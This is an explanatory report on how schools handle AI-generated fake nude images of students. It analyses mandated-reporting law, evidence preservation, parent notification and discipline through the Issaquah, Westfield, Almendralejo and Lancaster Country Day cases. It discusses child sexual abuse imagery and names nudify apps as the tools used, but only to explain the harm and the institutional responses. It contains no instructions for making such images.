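# How schools investigate and respond to AI-generated sexual images of students

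## What fake sexual images of students are, and what a school must decide

A fake sexual image is an AI-generated image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act that never took place. Since 2023, students in many countries have made such images of their classmates. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of AI incidents involving children, describes an early case in Almendralejo, Spain, where secondary school students turned clothed photographs of girls into fake nudes that then spread through messaging groups. Reports from American middle and high schools also began in 2023. Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel (2024) of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, pointed out that schools are often the first institutions to face the problem on any scale. The student who made the images, the girls they depict and the students looking at them may all be in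 the same class.

### The images

The usual tool is a nudify app, an app or website that quickly turns an uploaded photo of a clothed person into a realistic fake nude. These apps require no skill with photo-editing software, which faking a convincing nude used to take. Children can come across them in app stores, search results and social media advertisements, according to *How Do We Protect Children in the Age of AI?* (2025), an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI policy and research. The apps also do not consistently bar photos of minors, either in their terms of service or in practice, as Riana Pfefferkorn found in *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a policy brief that draws on 52 interviews with online platform staff, law enforcement officers, victims and others.

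The source photo can come from almost anywhere, including the girl's social media account, the school's website or the maker's own camera. The girls in Almendralejo had never used the app that produced the pictures of them, so no safeguard that depends on who the user is could have protected them. School lessons about not sending nudes don't help either, because the girl need not have sent anyone anything.

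A leaked photograph exposes the girl's actual body and usually betrays somebody's trust. A fake does not expose her body, so classmates and some adults can be tempted to treat it as a joke. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says in its *Guide to responding to image-based abuse involving AI deepfakes* (2026) that it is misleading to assume synthetic images are victimless. The harms it lists include shame, self-blame, isolation and the fear of not being believed. That fear is reasonable. TNG Consulting, which advises school administrators, warns in *When the Image Isn't Real* that someone whose face appears in a realistic fake can find it extremely difficult to convince others that it is fake.

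It is less obvious how much harm the picture does before anyone shares it. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt, in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, say that the harm from an image of child sexual abuse is complete as soon as the image exists. Others might reply that a girl who never learns of a picture on one boy's phone has not suffered from it. A school can act without settling this, since eSafety wants staff to respond even when the image has never left the device.

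A girl in a fake is better off in one respect than a girl whose real naked photo is leaked, because she has broken no rule. Under English law a teenager who takes a naked photo of herself commits an offence, so she may be afraid of getting into trouble if she reports a leak.

A complaint about a fake is harder to prove, though. A student whose real photo has leaked can often name the person she sent it to, and the inquiry starts there. Anyone who could see her social media account could have made a fake, and she may not know it exists. The evidence is on the maker's phone, in an app account or in messages between students, where she can't get it. The school may also think it has to establish whether the image is real before it acts. TNG Consulting advises against this and recommends that the response focus on support, safety and accountability.

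### Four terms from law and child protection

AI-generated child sexual abuse material (AI CSAM) is sexually explicit imagery of a minor made or altered with AI. It includes fake sexual images of real pupils as well as images of children who do not exist. According to Pfefferkorn, US federal law has long banned such altered pictures of real children, but some states have only recently extended their own laws to cover them. In England, the law on indecent images also covers computer-generated images that look like photographs.

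A mandated reporter is someone, such as a teacher, who must by law report suspected child abuse to the authorities. Most US states give school staff this duty. It is often unclear whether the duty covers fake sexual images, because the usual definition of abuse involves using a child to produce sexual material, and the student shown in a fake image took no part in making it.

Tip lines such as Pennsylvania's Safe2Say Something let students report a danger anonymously. This helps students who fear blame or retaliation, but a tip may contain little more than a rumour and a first name, and someone still has to read it and pass it to the right person.

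Title IX, the US law against sex discrimination in federally funded education, requires schools to respond to sexual harassment, even when there is also a police case. The Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights enforces the law, according to the magazine Government Technology.

### The decisions, in order

A school that receives a report must decide how to judge it without having seen the images, how to secure the evidence, whether to call the police or child protection, and when to tell the parents of the students depicted. It must also decide how to keep those students safe during the school day, how to discipline whoever was responsible, what to tell the wider community, and how to record the incident. It usually has to make several of these decisions on the same day.

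**Judging the report.** A school normally first hears of an image from a student. It is usually better to act on that account without viewing the picture, because each viewing exposes the victim to another person. The UK Council for Internet Safety's *Sharing nudes and semi-nudes* (2024), which advises schools in England on both real and AI images, tells staff to rely wherever possible on what students say about the content. It allows viewing only in a few situations, such as when staff cannot establish the facts otherwise, and then requires a second member of staff in the room and a signed record of the reasons. Fairness to the accused can slow a school's response, since they may deny everything when nobody has a picture to show. But delay can also harm the victim. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Education Week that the first reaction a student meets can shape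 how she gets past the episode (Banerji, *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?*, 2026).

**Securing the evidence.** Students often share the images in disappearing messages, which apps such as Snapchat delete soon after they are viewed, so the evidence can be gone within hours. In England, a teacher who takes a screenshot to preserve it commits an offence by copying sexual imagery of a child. eSafety recommends writing a description of the material and noting where it is. If the police will want a phone, the UK Council for Internet Safety advises staff to confiscate it, disconnect it from Wi-Fi and mobile data, switch it off immediately so that nobody can wipe it remotely, and lock it away until officers collect it. The victim wants the images gone, but telling students to delete them destroys evidence as well as limiting the spread, so a school needs to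 decide whether to involve the police first.

**Calling the police or child protection.** The Australian advice is to go to the police first, because they have the power to seize devices and conduct interviews. Many schools hesitate, partly for good reasons. The person they would be reporting is a child. Once a school gives English police names or specifics, they can no longer give it general advice about the case. They must record and investigate it, and the student may appear in their files in connection with a crime, although this isn't a criminal record. In the United States, schools' duty to report is unclear, which is another reason to wait. Some of Pfefferkorn's interviewees suspected that schools also wanted to hide the matter.

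**Telling the parents of those depicted.** English guidance advises schools to inform and involve parents early, unless that would put the child at risk, and to let the child help decide how the parents are told. A school may not know at first which parents to call, because one boy's phone may hold pictures of girls who have heard nothing about it, and the school may learn their names one at a time. The parents will also ask who did it. PTAC's *SRO FERPA FAQ's*, a federal guide on school police and privacy, explains that the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally requires US schools to get written consent from a parent, or from a student old enough to give it, before disclosing student records. The law has exceptions, including one for emergencies that threaten health or safety, but a nervous administrator may hesitate to rely on them. FERPA does not stop a school from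 telling parents that their own child is in the pictures.

**Keeping victims safe during the school day.** The girl may have a lesson the next morning with the boy and with others who have seen the images. Classmates who comment on or forward the images can victimise her again, and some will shut her out. The school can separate the students, offer counselling and give her a member of staff to go to. Separating them means someone has to change classes. If the boy moves before the school has reached a finding, his parents may call it a punishment without a hearing. If the girl moves, her schooling is disrupted because of what he did. eSafety asks schools to involve the victim in these choices.

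**Discipline.** Schools can suspend or expel students, or send them to a restorative programme, in which the person responsible faces the harm and tries to repair it. They first have to work out who did what, since making an image, forwarding it and merely receiving it are different acts. In the United States, schools may discipline students for off-campus conduct, meaning what they do outside school hours and premises, only under certain conditions. This matters because a student can make and send a fake from home. The accused is entitled to answer the allegation, and a rushed decision may be overturned. Pfefferkorn's interviewees described students' motives as ranging from a bad joke to bullying to sexual extortion, and disagreed on whether criminal charges were ever the right answer.

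**Informing the community.** Other families will hear of the incident whatever the school does. A letter to all parents can bring forward victims the school has not identified and ask students to stop sharing the images, but it can also lead people to guess at names and look for the pictures. eSafety tells schools to share details only with those who need them, to plan in advance what they will say to parents, and not to centre the response on the organisation's reputation. The last point matters because outsiders cannot tell whether a head teacher who says nothing is protecting the girls or the school.

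In England, the UK Council for Internet Safety asks schools to record every incident. If a school handles an incident alone, the record should include the reason for not referring it and the head's signature. Schools may delay making a record because they are wary of writing down an unproven accusation against a child, or because they know a lawyer may read it. A record in a school's own files is not an incident report, which is a structured record of a harmful event sent to a body that can act on it or learn from it.

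### Why the public record is partial

Few of these decisions become known outside the school. Student privacy laws lead US schools to withhold even general details, such as the circumstances of an incident or the background of the students, and Pfefferkorn notes that this keeps researchers from spotting unequal treatment in discipline or support. Material in a discipline file can also concern several children. A 2017 letter from the U.S. Department of Education discussed a district that held a video of an incident and witness statements about it. The district had classed the video as the education record of the students involved and could not afford software to blur the other students' faces. Schools may also settle incidents without telling anyone outside. Pfefferkorn offers this as one possible reason why some of the professionals she and her colleagues interviewed had barely heard of the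 problem while others thought it common.

Pfefferkorn and her colleagues chose schools from news reports, then used public records requests to obtain documents from four public school districts about incidents at five schools. They could not get an interview with any school leader.

Reporters cover these cases when something has gone wrong. In autumn 2025, fake nudes spread through a middle school in Louisiana. The case drew national coverage, including an AP report that PBS published (2026), after the school expelled one of the victims for starting a fight. Two boys eventually faced charges. Lawsuits and police inquiries bring out documents that schools would not release on their own, but they also mostly follow failures, such as a failure to report the incident. A school that secured the phones on the first morning, called every family and handled the rest to their satisfaction would leave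 hardly any public trace. The documented cases therefore show how a response can fail, but they are poor evidence of how often that happens.

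## Autumn 2023: the first cases, and whether they had to be reported

In October 2023, staff at Issaquah High School, in a suburb of Seattle, Washington, heard that a boy had made fake nudes of girls at the school. Their actions over the next six days are unusually well documented because parents went to the police and journalists later obtained the police report. 404 Media's *What Was She Supposed to Report?* first described the report. Singer's New York Times article *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* (2024) added the school district's reply, and the Snoqualmie Valley Record's *Schools navigate the new world of explicit AI-generated images* (2024) gave a day-by-day account.

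The report should be read with some caution, because the police and the school argued over the case and a detective recorded both sides. The school's own account comes mainly from a few sentences by a district spokesman.

The police report concerns a 14-year-old boy and at least six girls aged 14 and 15 (about seven, according to 404 Media). The girls' photos came from social media and school events. Students shared the images on Snapchat and looked at them at the lunch table, and some of the images reportedly reached a sister school. One witness told police that the boy was planning to make more.

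### Six days in Issaquah

The principal said staff learned of the images, then still a rumour, on Wednesday 18 October. Issaquah Reporter's *Issaquah teen distributes AI-generated nude photos of female students* (2023) gives the date as 17 October, citing the police chief, Paula Schwan. The school began contacting parents whose daughters might be in the pictures, but handled the investigation itself.

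On Thursday afternoon an assistant principal interviewed the boy. He admitted making some of the images. She found none on his phone.

On Friday 20 October a girl's parents, who had learned little from the school, reported a sex offence to the Issaquah police. They feared such a picture would ruin their daughter's reputation and hurt her career. Two more parents then made reports. When police phoned the school, the assistant principal told them about the boy's admission and said the school was still investigating.

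A detective called again on Monday 23 October. The assistant principal refused to hand over the school's documents without a search warrant. The detective asked why she had not told the police, and the report records her reply as "What was she supposed to report?" The detective answered that she was a mandated reporter. The assistant principal also said that she had a couple more things to do before she could report the crime, and that there had been no time because it had all happened on Friday. The detective asked when she had interviewed the boy, and she said it was on Thursday afternoon.

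On Tuesday 24 October, detectives interviewed students and again told school officials that they had a duty to report. That afternoon the assistant principal filed a report with the state's Child Protective Services (CPS), six days after the date the principal gave.

The assistant principal's question may have been sincere, though it is easy to hear it as evasion. She had a confession but no picture, and her district's lawyers thought schools did not have to report fakes to the police. It is unclear whether she already had that advice on the Monday. Her other answers are harder to defend, because planning to report a crime after a few more steps means already accepting that there is a crime to report.

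The delay had practical consequences. By the time the police heard of the case, the boy had known for a day that the school was asking questions. The assistant principal found no images on his phone, but he could have deleted them, they could have been in an app or on friends' phones, or she could have missed them. Police can get a warrant to find out, which an assistant principal can't do.

According to 404 Media, the school also assigned its inquiry to a staff member who had been depicted in a fake nude. This was unfair to the staff member, who had to question students despite being a victim, to the boy, who could fairly complain that his investigator was not impartial, and to the girls, whose case rested on an inquiry that his family could attack. The police or another school could have taken over the interviews if the school had called for help on the Wednesday.

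The families complained about how the school informed them. In KIRO 7's *No charges as AI-generated nude pictures of female students circulate around Issaquah*, one mother said the school had not told her right away that her child was a victim. The district answered that it had notified all families of students "confirmed to have been involved". According to the police report, staff called parents of girls who were only possibly involved, so perhaps the school reached some families early and others late. PetaPixel's *Police Report Reveals How Deepfake Nude Photos Took Over a High School*, which summarises 404 Media's findings, reports that the district told the suspected victims but only sometimes told their parents.

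### Whether Washington law required a report

The district told Singer that it had reported the images to CPS "out of an abundance of caution" and that it was "not required to report fake images to the police".

Washington's child abuse reporting law, *RCW 26.44.030*, required school staff who had "reasonable cause to believe that a child has suffered abuse or neglect" to report it to the police or to the state's Department of Children, Youth, and Families, which runs Child Protective Services. They had to report at the first opportunity and within 48 hours at most.

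The district's statement was literally correct, because Washington law let a school report to either the police or the department, even when the photograph was real. The detective had overstated the rule in telling the assistant principal that reporting sexual abuse to law enforcement was mandatory. But the district's statement does not settle whether the school had to report to anyone, and until the Tuesday the school had told neither the police nor CPS.

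Whether the cases had to be reported depends on whether a fake nude counts as abuse. Washington State's *RCW 26.44.020* defines abuse to include sexual exploitation, which covers obscene or pornographic photographing, filming, or "depicting" of a child "by any person". Two parts of this definition support the view that the district had to report. "Depicting" is broader than photographing or filming, and a realistic fake of a named girl depicts her. "By any person" includes a classmate as well as a parent or a stranger.

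There are three arguments on the district's side, and none of them is silly.

The first argument is that a girl in a fake took no part in making it, a difficulty Pfefferkorn found in most states' laws. A narrower definition in Washington's child care rules fits this argument. The Washington State Legislature's *WAC 110-30-0030* defines sexual exploitation to include causing a child to participate in sexual activity for somebody to film. But the rule's list of examples is expressly open-ended, and school staff were subject to the statute, which does not require the child to have taken part.

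The second argument is that a nude picture may not meet the legal definition of "pornographic." Mary Anne Franks, president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, made this point about a California case, according to the Snoqualmie Valley Record. A lawyer could use this argument, but it is a strange one for a school to rely on when it has not seen the images.

The third is that the state's criminal law seemed not to cover fakes. Russell Brown, who directed the state's association of prosecuting attorneys, told Crosscut (*WA bill would add explicit deepfakes to child pornography laws*, 2024) that putting a real person's face on sexual material fell into a "loophole". If prosecutors thought that, a school's lawyers could reasonably think it too. But a school's duty to report did not depend on a crime, because the reporting law had its own definition of abuse, which also covered injury by any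 person that harms a child's health, welfare or safety.

The Issaquah district's written procedure set a stricter standard for reporting than its lawyers did. Staff "need not verify" that abuse had taken place, and were to report any information that might reasonably relate to it. The procedure encouraged staff who were unsure, as the assistant principal was, to call CPS and discuss the case. Seattle Public Schools also tells its staff that they need not verify abuse before reporting it.

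The state law also allows for "screened-out reports", which the department decides are not credible reports of abuse and does not investigate. Reporting too much can do harm, because a report must name the accused if the school knows who it is, and in this case the accused was 14. But CPS is responsible for deciding whether an allegation amounts to abuse, and it cannot do that if schools decide first.

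The simplest test is whether the school met the 48-hour deadline. If reasonable cause arose on Wednesday, when staff heard the rumour, the school had until Friday. If it arose with the boy's admission on Thursday afternoon, the school had until Saturday afternoon, because the law made no exception for weekends. The report went in on Tuesday. It was on time only if the school had no reasonable cause to suspect abuse until after the weekend, which is hard to believe because staff had the boy's admission on Thursday.

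On the wording of the statute, the school probably had to report and did so late. This is a reading of the text, not a court's finding, and the statute was ambiguous enough that a careful administrator could have got it wrong. According to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, a mandated reporter who *knowingly* fails to report commits a gross misdemeanour, so someone who was wrongly advised that there was nothing to report can say that they did not know.

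The school's refusal to hand over documents looks harder to justify. Under the same section of the code, police or the department investigating alleged abuse "shall have access to all relevant records of the child" that mandated reporters hold. The school may have been thinking of the federal privacy law, FERPA, and the phrase "of the child" might not cover a discipline file on the accused boy. But that doubt doesn't apply to records about the girls, and the assistant principal seems to have refused to hand over anything.

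The school and police also disagreed during the case about how to interview students, although rules for this already existed. The principal and assistant principal proposed conflicting procedures, and the police recorded setbacks and friction. State law lets police interview children at school without their parents, but requires them to find out whether the child wants someone else in the room. It also requires the state school directors' association to write a model policy on such interviews.

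State officials had reason to know that schools struggled to respond to sexual assault. Washington's education office had commissioned a consultation on the subject, which ended in March 2023 and found that staff training, procedures and mandatory reporting needed improvement (OSPI, 2023). Students who took part asked for more survivor-centred responses.

### The prosecutor's refusal and the law of March 2024

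In November 2023 the police chief sounded confident of a prosecution, telling the Issaquah Reporter there was "zero indication the prosecutor will not press charges," though she said the investigation had to finish first. According to PetaPixel, the police found probable cause to charge the boy with cyber harassment. They sent the case to the juvenile division of the King County prosecutor's office, which turned it down. The city confirmed this in response to a records request by Koebler (2024, *Issaquah court records*), writing "Disposition - Refused" without giving a reason.

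The choice of charge suggests that the police saw the same loophole as Brown and had to use a harassment law for something closer to a sexual offence. An attorney told KIRO 7 that no state or federal law addressed the making of deepfakes. That was too broad, at least for pictures of children. In March 2024 the FBI warned publicly that distributing realistic AI-made sexual images of identifiable minors is illegal. A federal prosecutor might still not want to bring a case against a 14-year-old.

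The school's sanction was a temporary expulsion, and the boy later returned. Other schools, in Beverly Hills for instance, moved to permanent removal.

State lawmakers told reporters that they wanted to change the law because of the Issaquah case. Tina Orwall, the bill's main sponsor, said she had taken up the subject after a White House working group, so the case may have added urgency to a bill that would have come anyway. The bill passed the House 95 to 0 and the Senate 49 to 0, and the governor signed it in March 2024.

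According to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report SHB 1999* (2024), existing offences concerning sexual depictions of minors now cover a "fabricated depiction of an identifiable minor", meaning a realistic image, made or altered digitally, of a child in sexually explicit conduct that never took place. As under the older definitions, such conduct includes nudity shown for the viewer's sexual stimulation. Prosecutors must establish who the child is, and defendants cannot argue that they didn't know the image was fake. The law also created an offence of disclosing fabricated intimate images, which applies to people aged 17 or younger only if they acted intentionally and maliciously. The people depicted gained a right to sue.

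Brown had to answer a free speech objection, because in 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down parts of a federal ban on computer-generated sexual images of children who do not exist. Brown replied that a deepfake uses a real child's face, which is why the bill covers only identifiable victims.

For schools the important provisions are the ones on young offenders. They depend on the age of the child in the picture:

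| What a minor does with a fake | Child depicted is 13 or older | Child depicted is 12 or younger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sends it to others | Misdemeanour or gross misdemeanour | Felony |
| Makes it and shares it with nobody | Not among the listed acts | Felony |
| Possesses it and does nothing else | No liability | Possible felony |

A high school boy who makes a fake sexual image of a 14-year-old and keeps it to himself therefore seems to fall outside these offences, while a middle school boy who makes one of a 12-year-old and keeps it may have committed a felony. These limits were written for real images, mostly with teenagers' consensual sexting in mind, or at least in a form that suits it. The new law extended them to fakes, which they fit poorly because the people depicted did not consent.

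If the law had been in force in October 2023, the Issaquah boy's case would have depended on the sharing of the images. Prosecutors could still have declined the case.

The 2024 law changed the criminal offences and the right to sue, but not the duty to report. In April 2024 the Snoqualmie Valley Record noted that legislation on mandated reporting was still unclear about deepfakes. The state's information sheet for mandated reporters, as provided by Island Health (2026), lists six things they must report, including sexual abuse and sexual exploitation. It does not mention fake images, and it refers readers to the statute for definitions.

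The duty to report is much clearer when the reporting law is read alongside the criminal law. The criminal law now treats a fake of a real child as a sexual depiction of that child, so a school's lawyers would struggle to argue that the fake is not a pornographic "depicting" under the reporting law. The remaining doubt is mostly about pictures that a teenager made but never sent, which the criminal law may not cover. A teacher who reads only the information sheet still has to work this out alone. Pfefferkorn recommends that states name fake nudes in their reporting laws, and that districts set their own policy before an incident and train staff in it. Washington's legislators could do the first by adding one sentence to the law. Pennsylvania also had a gap, which came to light through a private school in Lancaster.

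### Westfield: the police knew, and parents still objected

The same question hardly arose at Westfield High School in New Jersey. In October 2023, tenth-grade girls, aged about 15, told administrators that boys in their class had made fake sexual images of them. The district says it immediately opened an investigation, promptly notified the police, and kept them involved throughout, along with the school resource officer, a police officer who works in the school. The principal emailed parents, on the same day according to the district, and counsellors offered the students group and individual support. This was a better start than Issaquah's on nearly every point, although most of the evidence for it comes from the district itself.

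Parents were still unhappy, and Singer's report shows why. Francesca Mani, one of the girls, who was 14 and has since campaigned publicly, said that administrators took some of the boys aside quietly but called the girls to the office by name over the school intercom. If so, the school told everyone in the building who the victims were before most students could have known. It could easily have avoided this by sending someone to the classroom.

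In an email to parents, the principal described "a situation that resulted in widespread misinformation" and also called it a "very serious incident". The principal wrote that the school believed "any created images have been deleted and are not being circulated", but it is difficult to see how a school could have known this. Another girl and her family sued one boy and his parents, alleging that he had copied photos from several girls' accounts, made the images over the summer and shared them in a Snapchat group. The Manis are not part of the suit. If the allegations are true, the images had been on other students' phones for weeks or months before the school began asking about them.

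Francesca's mother, Dorota Mani, said administrators told her they had suspended the accused boy for one or two days. The district would not comment because student discipline is confidential. It may have had reasons for a short suspension that it could not share, but a family told only the length of the suspension cannot know whether it did.

Parents filed harassment complaints that autumn. At a school board meeting in late March 2024, Dorota Mani said the school had still not given parents an official report on the incident, and accused the district of a "master class of making this incident vanish into thin air". The superintendent, Raymond González, replied in a statement that the district was educating students and establishing clear guidelines. He also pointed to measures to prevent such incidents on school networks and devices. Those measures would have done little here if the boy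 made the images in the summer and shared them on Snapchat.

Francesca Mani argued that an AI policy at the school would have protected students like her. A policy probably would not have prevented the images, for the same reason. But it could have addressed some of what went wrong afterwards by setting out how staff should fetch a victim from class, what the school may tell her parents about the outcome, and when they can expect a report.

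Calling the police promptly gets the evidence to the right people and protects the school from the accusation made in Issaquah, but the school alone decided to use the intercom, send the email and stay silent for months.

### Almendralejo: a criminal case from the start

In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, parents and police led the response. Murcia Today's *Nude photos of underage girls created with artificial intelligence spread across Spain* reported in September 2023 that more than 20 mothers had found fake nudes of their daughters, aged 12 to 17, circulating. One of the mothers, the gynaecologist Miriam Al Adib, brought the case to public attention.

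Another mother told Reuters that the pictures had by then been circulating in WhatsApp groups since July. NSEMGH's *Spain sentences 15 schoolchildren over AI-generated naked images* (2024), a repost of a Guardian report, quotes her as saying that many girls had suffered anxiety attacks in silence because they "were afraid to tell and be blamed for it". So the longest delay in this case came before any adult knew, and no reporting duty on teachers could have shortened it. An anonymous tip line might have, as might the girls' confidence that adults would believe them.

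On 20 June 2024, a juvenile court in Badajoz, the provincial capital, convicted 15 schoolchildren on 20 counts of creating child abuse images and 20 counts of offences against the victims' moral integrity. It sentenced each of them to a year's probation, although early coverage had said that the suspects faced up to nine years in prison. The court made the judgment public in July. Scottish Legal News' *Spain* quotes the court as saying it had been proved that the minors used AI applications. This is the only one of the three cases with court findings against the students responsible, and the findings came about nine months after the first police inquiries.

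A conviction has some value for the girls that a school sanction lacks, because a court has publicly stated that what happened to them was a crime and the boys received more than a day or two at home. Probation also kept the boys out of custody, which partly answers the concern that criminal law is too blunt for children. But nine months is most of a school year to wait, and a court does not decide whether the girls have to sit near the boys in class during that time.

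The legal basis remained in some doubt after the verdict. Sánchez Benítez (2025), in *¿Es posible sancionar penalmente en España la difusión de las deepfakes pornográficas?*, used the judgment to ask whether Spanish criminal law can punish the spreading of pornographic deepfakes at all. In November 2025 Spain's data protection agency took another route and fined a person €2,000 for distributing several of the Almendralejo images, which Ara's *Groundbreaking sanction* (2025) described as a first. In February 2026 three Spanish ministries were still working through the criminal liability for such images in the government's *Informe técnico sobre la posible responsabilidad penal derivada de la generación* (2026).

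## Lancaster Country Day School, 2023 to 2026: a tip that was not passed on

Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Manheim Township, Pennsylvania, had an anonymous tip and a denial, whereas the school in Issaquah had a confession when it put off calling anyone. The tip turned out to be right, and the two boys responsible went on making fake sexual images of girls for about six months after it came in.

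The boys, both 14, used photos of girls from social media, yearbooks and video calls to make AI-generated sexual images, which they exchanged in a private chat on Discord, a messaging platform. According to the Lancaster County District Attorney's Office, one of them exposed this in November 2023 by posting an image, apparently by mistake, in a chat room with other students at the school. A student there saw the image, deleted it and removed the boy from the chat.

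### From the tip to the search warrant

That month somebody sent a tip to Safe2Say Something, the anonymous tip line run by the state attorney general's office. The sender named a student and reported a rumour that he had AI-altered nudes of other students and had sent them through Discord or another messaging app. The head of the school later told police that the boy had denied it, as Scolforo reported in *A teen boy has been removed from school* (2024). The school did not call the police or ChildLine, Pennsylvania's child abuse hotline.

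The two sides disagree about what else staff did. Families suing the school allege that staff interviewed only the accused boy, examined no devices and told none of the parents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026), a summary of the families' federal complaint. The school says it investigated and reported its findings to the attorney general's office in December 2023, according to WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026).

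The 14-year-old boy's denial settled very little. The other members of the chat room went to the same school, and at least one of them had seen a picture. It isn't clear whether staff knew this. If they did, they could have checked his story with those students, and if they didn't, police could have found out from Discord.

In May 2024 some parents heard about the images, and the school received more information about the same allegations. The families say a parent went to the police on 29 May. The school reported to ChildLine on 4 June but again did not call the police. The district attorney's office says the criminal investigation began because parents came forward.

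The case went to the police department covering the area where the suspect lived. A detective obtained a search warrant, and investigators seized an iPhone in August, nine months after the tip. The evidence had survived largely because Discord still had it, and a search of its records produced 347 images and videos. If the boys had used an app with disappearing messages, the evidence would probably have been gone by then. The phone also held child sexual abuse material unrelated to the classmates, according to the district attorney's office, and a school interview would not have uncovered it.

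Police first identified 22 victims. By early November 2024 they had identified 46, of whom 38 were current students and eight were former students, according to Government Technology. In December the district attorney's office gave the number as 60, made up of 48 students from the school and 12 acquaintances from outside it. All were female, and all but one were under 18. The true number may be higher, because some people in the images were still unidentified in March 2026, according to Scolforo's *Two private school boys get probation for using AI* (2026).

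Some of the girls learned of the images in May 2024. Others did not find out until that November, a year after the tip, when investigators asked them to identify themselves in the pictures, according to Stalnecker's *Lancaster Country Day AI incident moves lawmakers to push changes*. One victim later told the court that girls had confided their distress to one of the boys, who responded with "fake empathy" while his own part was still secret.

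### The walkout and the departures

On Friday 8 November 2024 most of the 225 upper school students walked out of class, chanting "Hear us. Acknowledge us. See us." The head told students that "something awful has happened in our community" and apologised for any missteps.

The following Monday, Matthew Faranda-Diedrich, a lawyer for many of the victims, wrote to the school's trustees and gave them 48 hours to commit to eight requests, starting with immediate administrative leave for the head and the resignations of the head and the board president. He also asked for mandated reporter training run by lawyers, a full-time resource officer, free outside counselling, and a forensics firm to find out where the images had gone. The families also wanted no further interaction with victims without their parents' written consent. Faranda-Diedrich ended with a formal notice not to destroy any records.

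The deadline passed on Wednesday without a resignation. The families moved to sue on Thursday, and by Friday 15 November the head and the board president had both left. The trustees said only that something they had learned in the previous week led them to this decision. They did not disclose what it was, so the departures are not evidence that either person had broken a rule. The head of the upper school had already resigned in September, and it is unclear whether that was related to the images.

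### Why the district attorney found no duty to report

In early December 2024 the district attorney, Heather Adams, announced juvenile charges against the two boys, including 59 counts each of sexual abuse of children. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Two Lancaster students were charged with 59 counts of sexual abuse* (2024) reported that the school was by then under mounting pressure over its response. But Adams also said that no employee had committed a crime by failing to report.

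She reasoned from the legal definition of child abuse. School staff in Pennsylvania must report suspected child abuse, but the state's child protection law does not generally count harm that one child does to another as abuse. The law listed some exceptions, which staff had to report even if a child was responsible: rape, involuntary deviate sexual intercourse, sexual assault, aggravated indecent assault, indecent assault and indecent exposure. The list did not include sexual abuse of children, the offence that covers making sexual images of minors. Because the boys were minors, the law did not require staff to report them.

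This argument is much stronger than the Issaquah district's. Washington's definition of abuse included sexual exploitation "by any person", which covers a classmate, whereas Pennsylvania's law explicitly excluded classmates, presumably to keep playground fights from becoming child abuse cases. The listed exceptions are all acts normally committed in person, and the legislators do not seem to have considered that a boy could sexually harm 60 people with a phone.

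Faranda-Diedrich had argued the opposite in his letter. He wrote that mandated reporters must report a claim whether or not they believe it, that wilful failure to do so is a felony, and that state and federal law had long banned sexual images of children, including deepfakes. He may well have been right about the ban, but that doesn't answer Adams, because an act can be a serious crime without being one that teachers must report.

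Mission Kids (2025), a child advocacy centre, told state senators that the child protection law applies only when there is a real, identifiable child victim. This requirement is another gap, which did not matter in Lancaster but could matter elsewhere. A teacher who cannot tell whether the girl in an image exists would not know whether the law applies.

Adams found that staff were not obliged to call the police, and she urged legislators to make staff report AI-generated material. James Malone, a Democratic state senator from Lancaster County, blamed "the adults in the room not immediately contacting the police".

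### The criminal law changed first

Legislators had first changed the criminal law. Act 125 of 2024 passed both chambers unanimously and took effect on 20 December 2024, about two weeks after the charges. It made possessing or distributing AI CSAM a felony, and distributing a fake sexual image of a minor to harass someone a misdemeanour. The senator who sponsored it wrote in the Pennsylvania Municipal League's *Protecting Children from Being Exploited by AI Technology* (2026) that the older law clearly covered photographs taken with a camera but did not adequately cover computer-made or manipulated images. Act 35 of 2025 bars making or spreading deepfakes with intent to mislead or cause harm, according to Public Source, a Pittsburgh newsroom.

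Prosecutors therefore had to charge the Lancaster boys under the older wording. The text of Act 125 on the legal website Justia shows that the earlier offence covered a "computer depiction" of a child in a prohibited sexual act or a simulation of one. A defence lawyer could have disputed whether a real girl's face on a fake body fitted that description, but the boys admitted the offences, so no court had to decide. Heidi Freese, who defended one of them, said afterwards that the interesting legal issues would be settled in a different case.

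CSE Institute's *Lancaster County Teens Receive Probation* (2026), from a centre at Villanova University's law school, argues that the criminal law is still too narrow because Act 125 targets spreading such images and leaves out making or possessing them. That is true of the misdemeanour, but Adams described the felony as covering possession too, so a boy who keeps a fake nude of a classmate to himself seems to be at greater legal risk in Pennsylvania than in Washington.

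### Probation

In March 2026 both boys, by then 16, admitted 59 felonies for making the images, and county judge Leonard Brown adjudicated them delinquent, according to The Express' *Lancaster County teenagers admit to using AI to create nude images* (2026). Adjudication is the juvenile court's counterpart of a conviction, though some later accounts describe the outcome as a guilty plea.

The hearing on 25 March was open to the public, which is unusual for a juvenile court. More than 100 students and parents came. Victims described anxiety attacks, trouble with schoolwork and fear that the pictures would resurface. One said that all her friends had changed schools and that she had "needed trauma therapy to even walk around my neighborhood". The boys turned down several chances to speak, and Brown said he had not heard either of them apologise or take responsibility.

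Brown gave each boy six months' probation and 60 hours of community service and barred them from contacting the victims. He told them that adults would probably have been headed to state prison. If they stay out of trouble, the case can be expunged after two years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lancaster County teens who created AI nude images of classmates* (2026) put the restitution at $12,000, which is meant to pay for counselling. If that is the total, it is $200 for each of the 60 victims.

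The probation was for six months, half as long as the year the Spanish court gave the Almendralejo students, and it came 28 months after the tip. Freese called the process "regrettable, long, torturous" for everyone involved.

### The lawsuits, and who had the tip

Adams's finding settled only whether staff had committed a crime. A civil court can ask whether the school acted reasonably, regardless of the definition of child abuse. In June 2026 more than a dozen girls and parents sued in federal court. Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* described the defendants as the school and several unnamed AI companies. The version of the complaint filed on 23 November 2026 has 13 students and 18 parents as plaintiffs. They accuse the school of negligence and of breaching Title IX through "deliberate indifference", which means roughly that it knew of sexual harassment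 and responded in a clearly unreasonable way.

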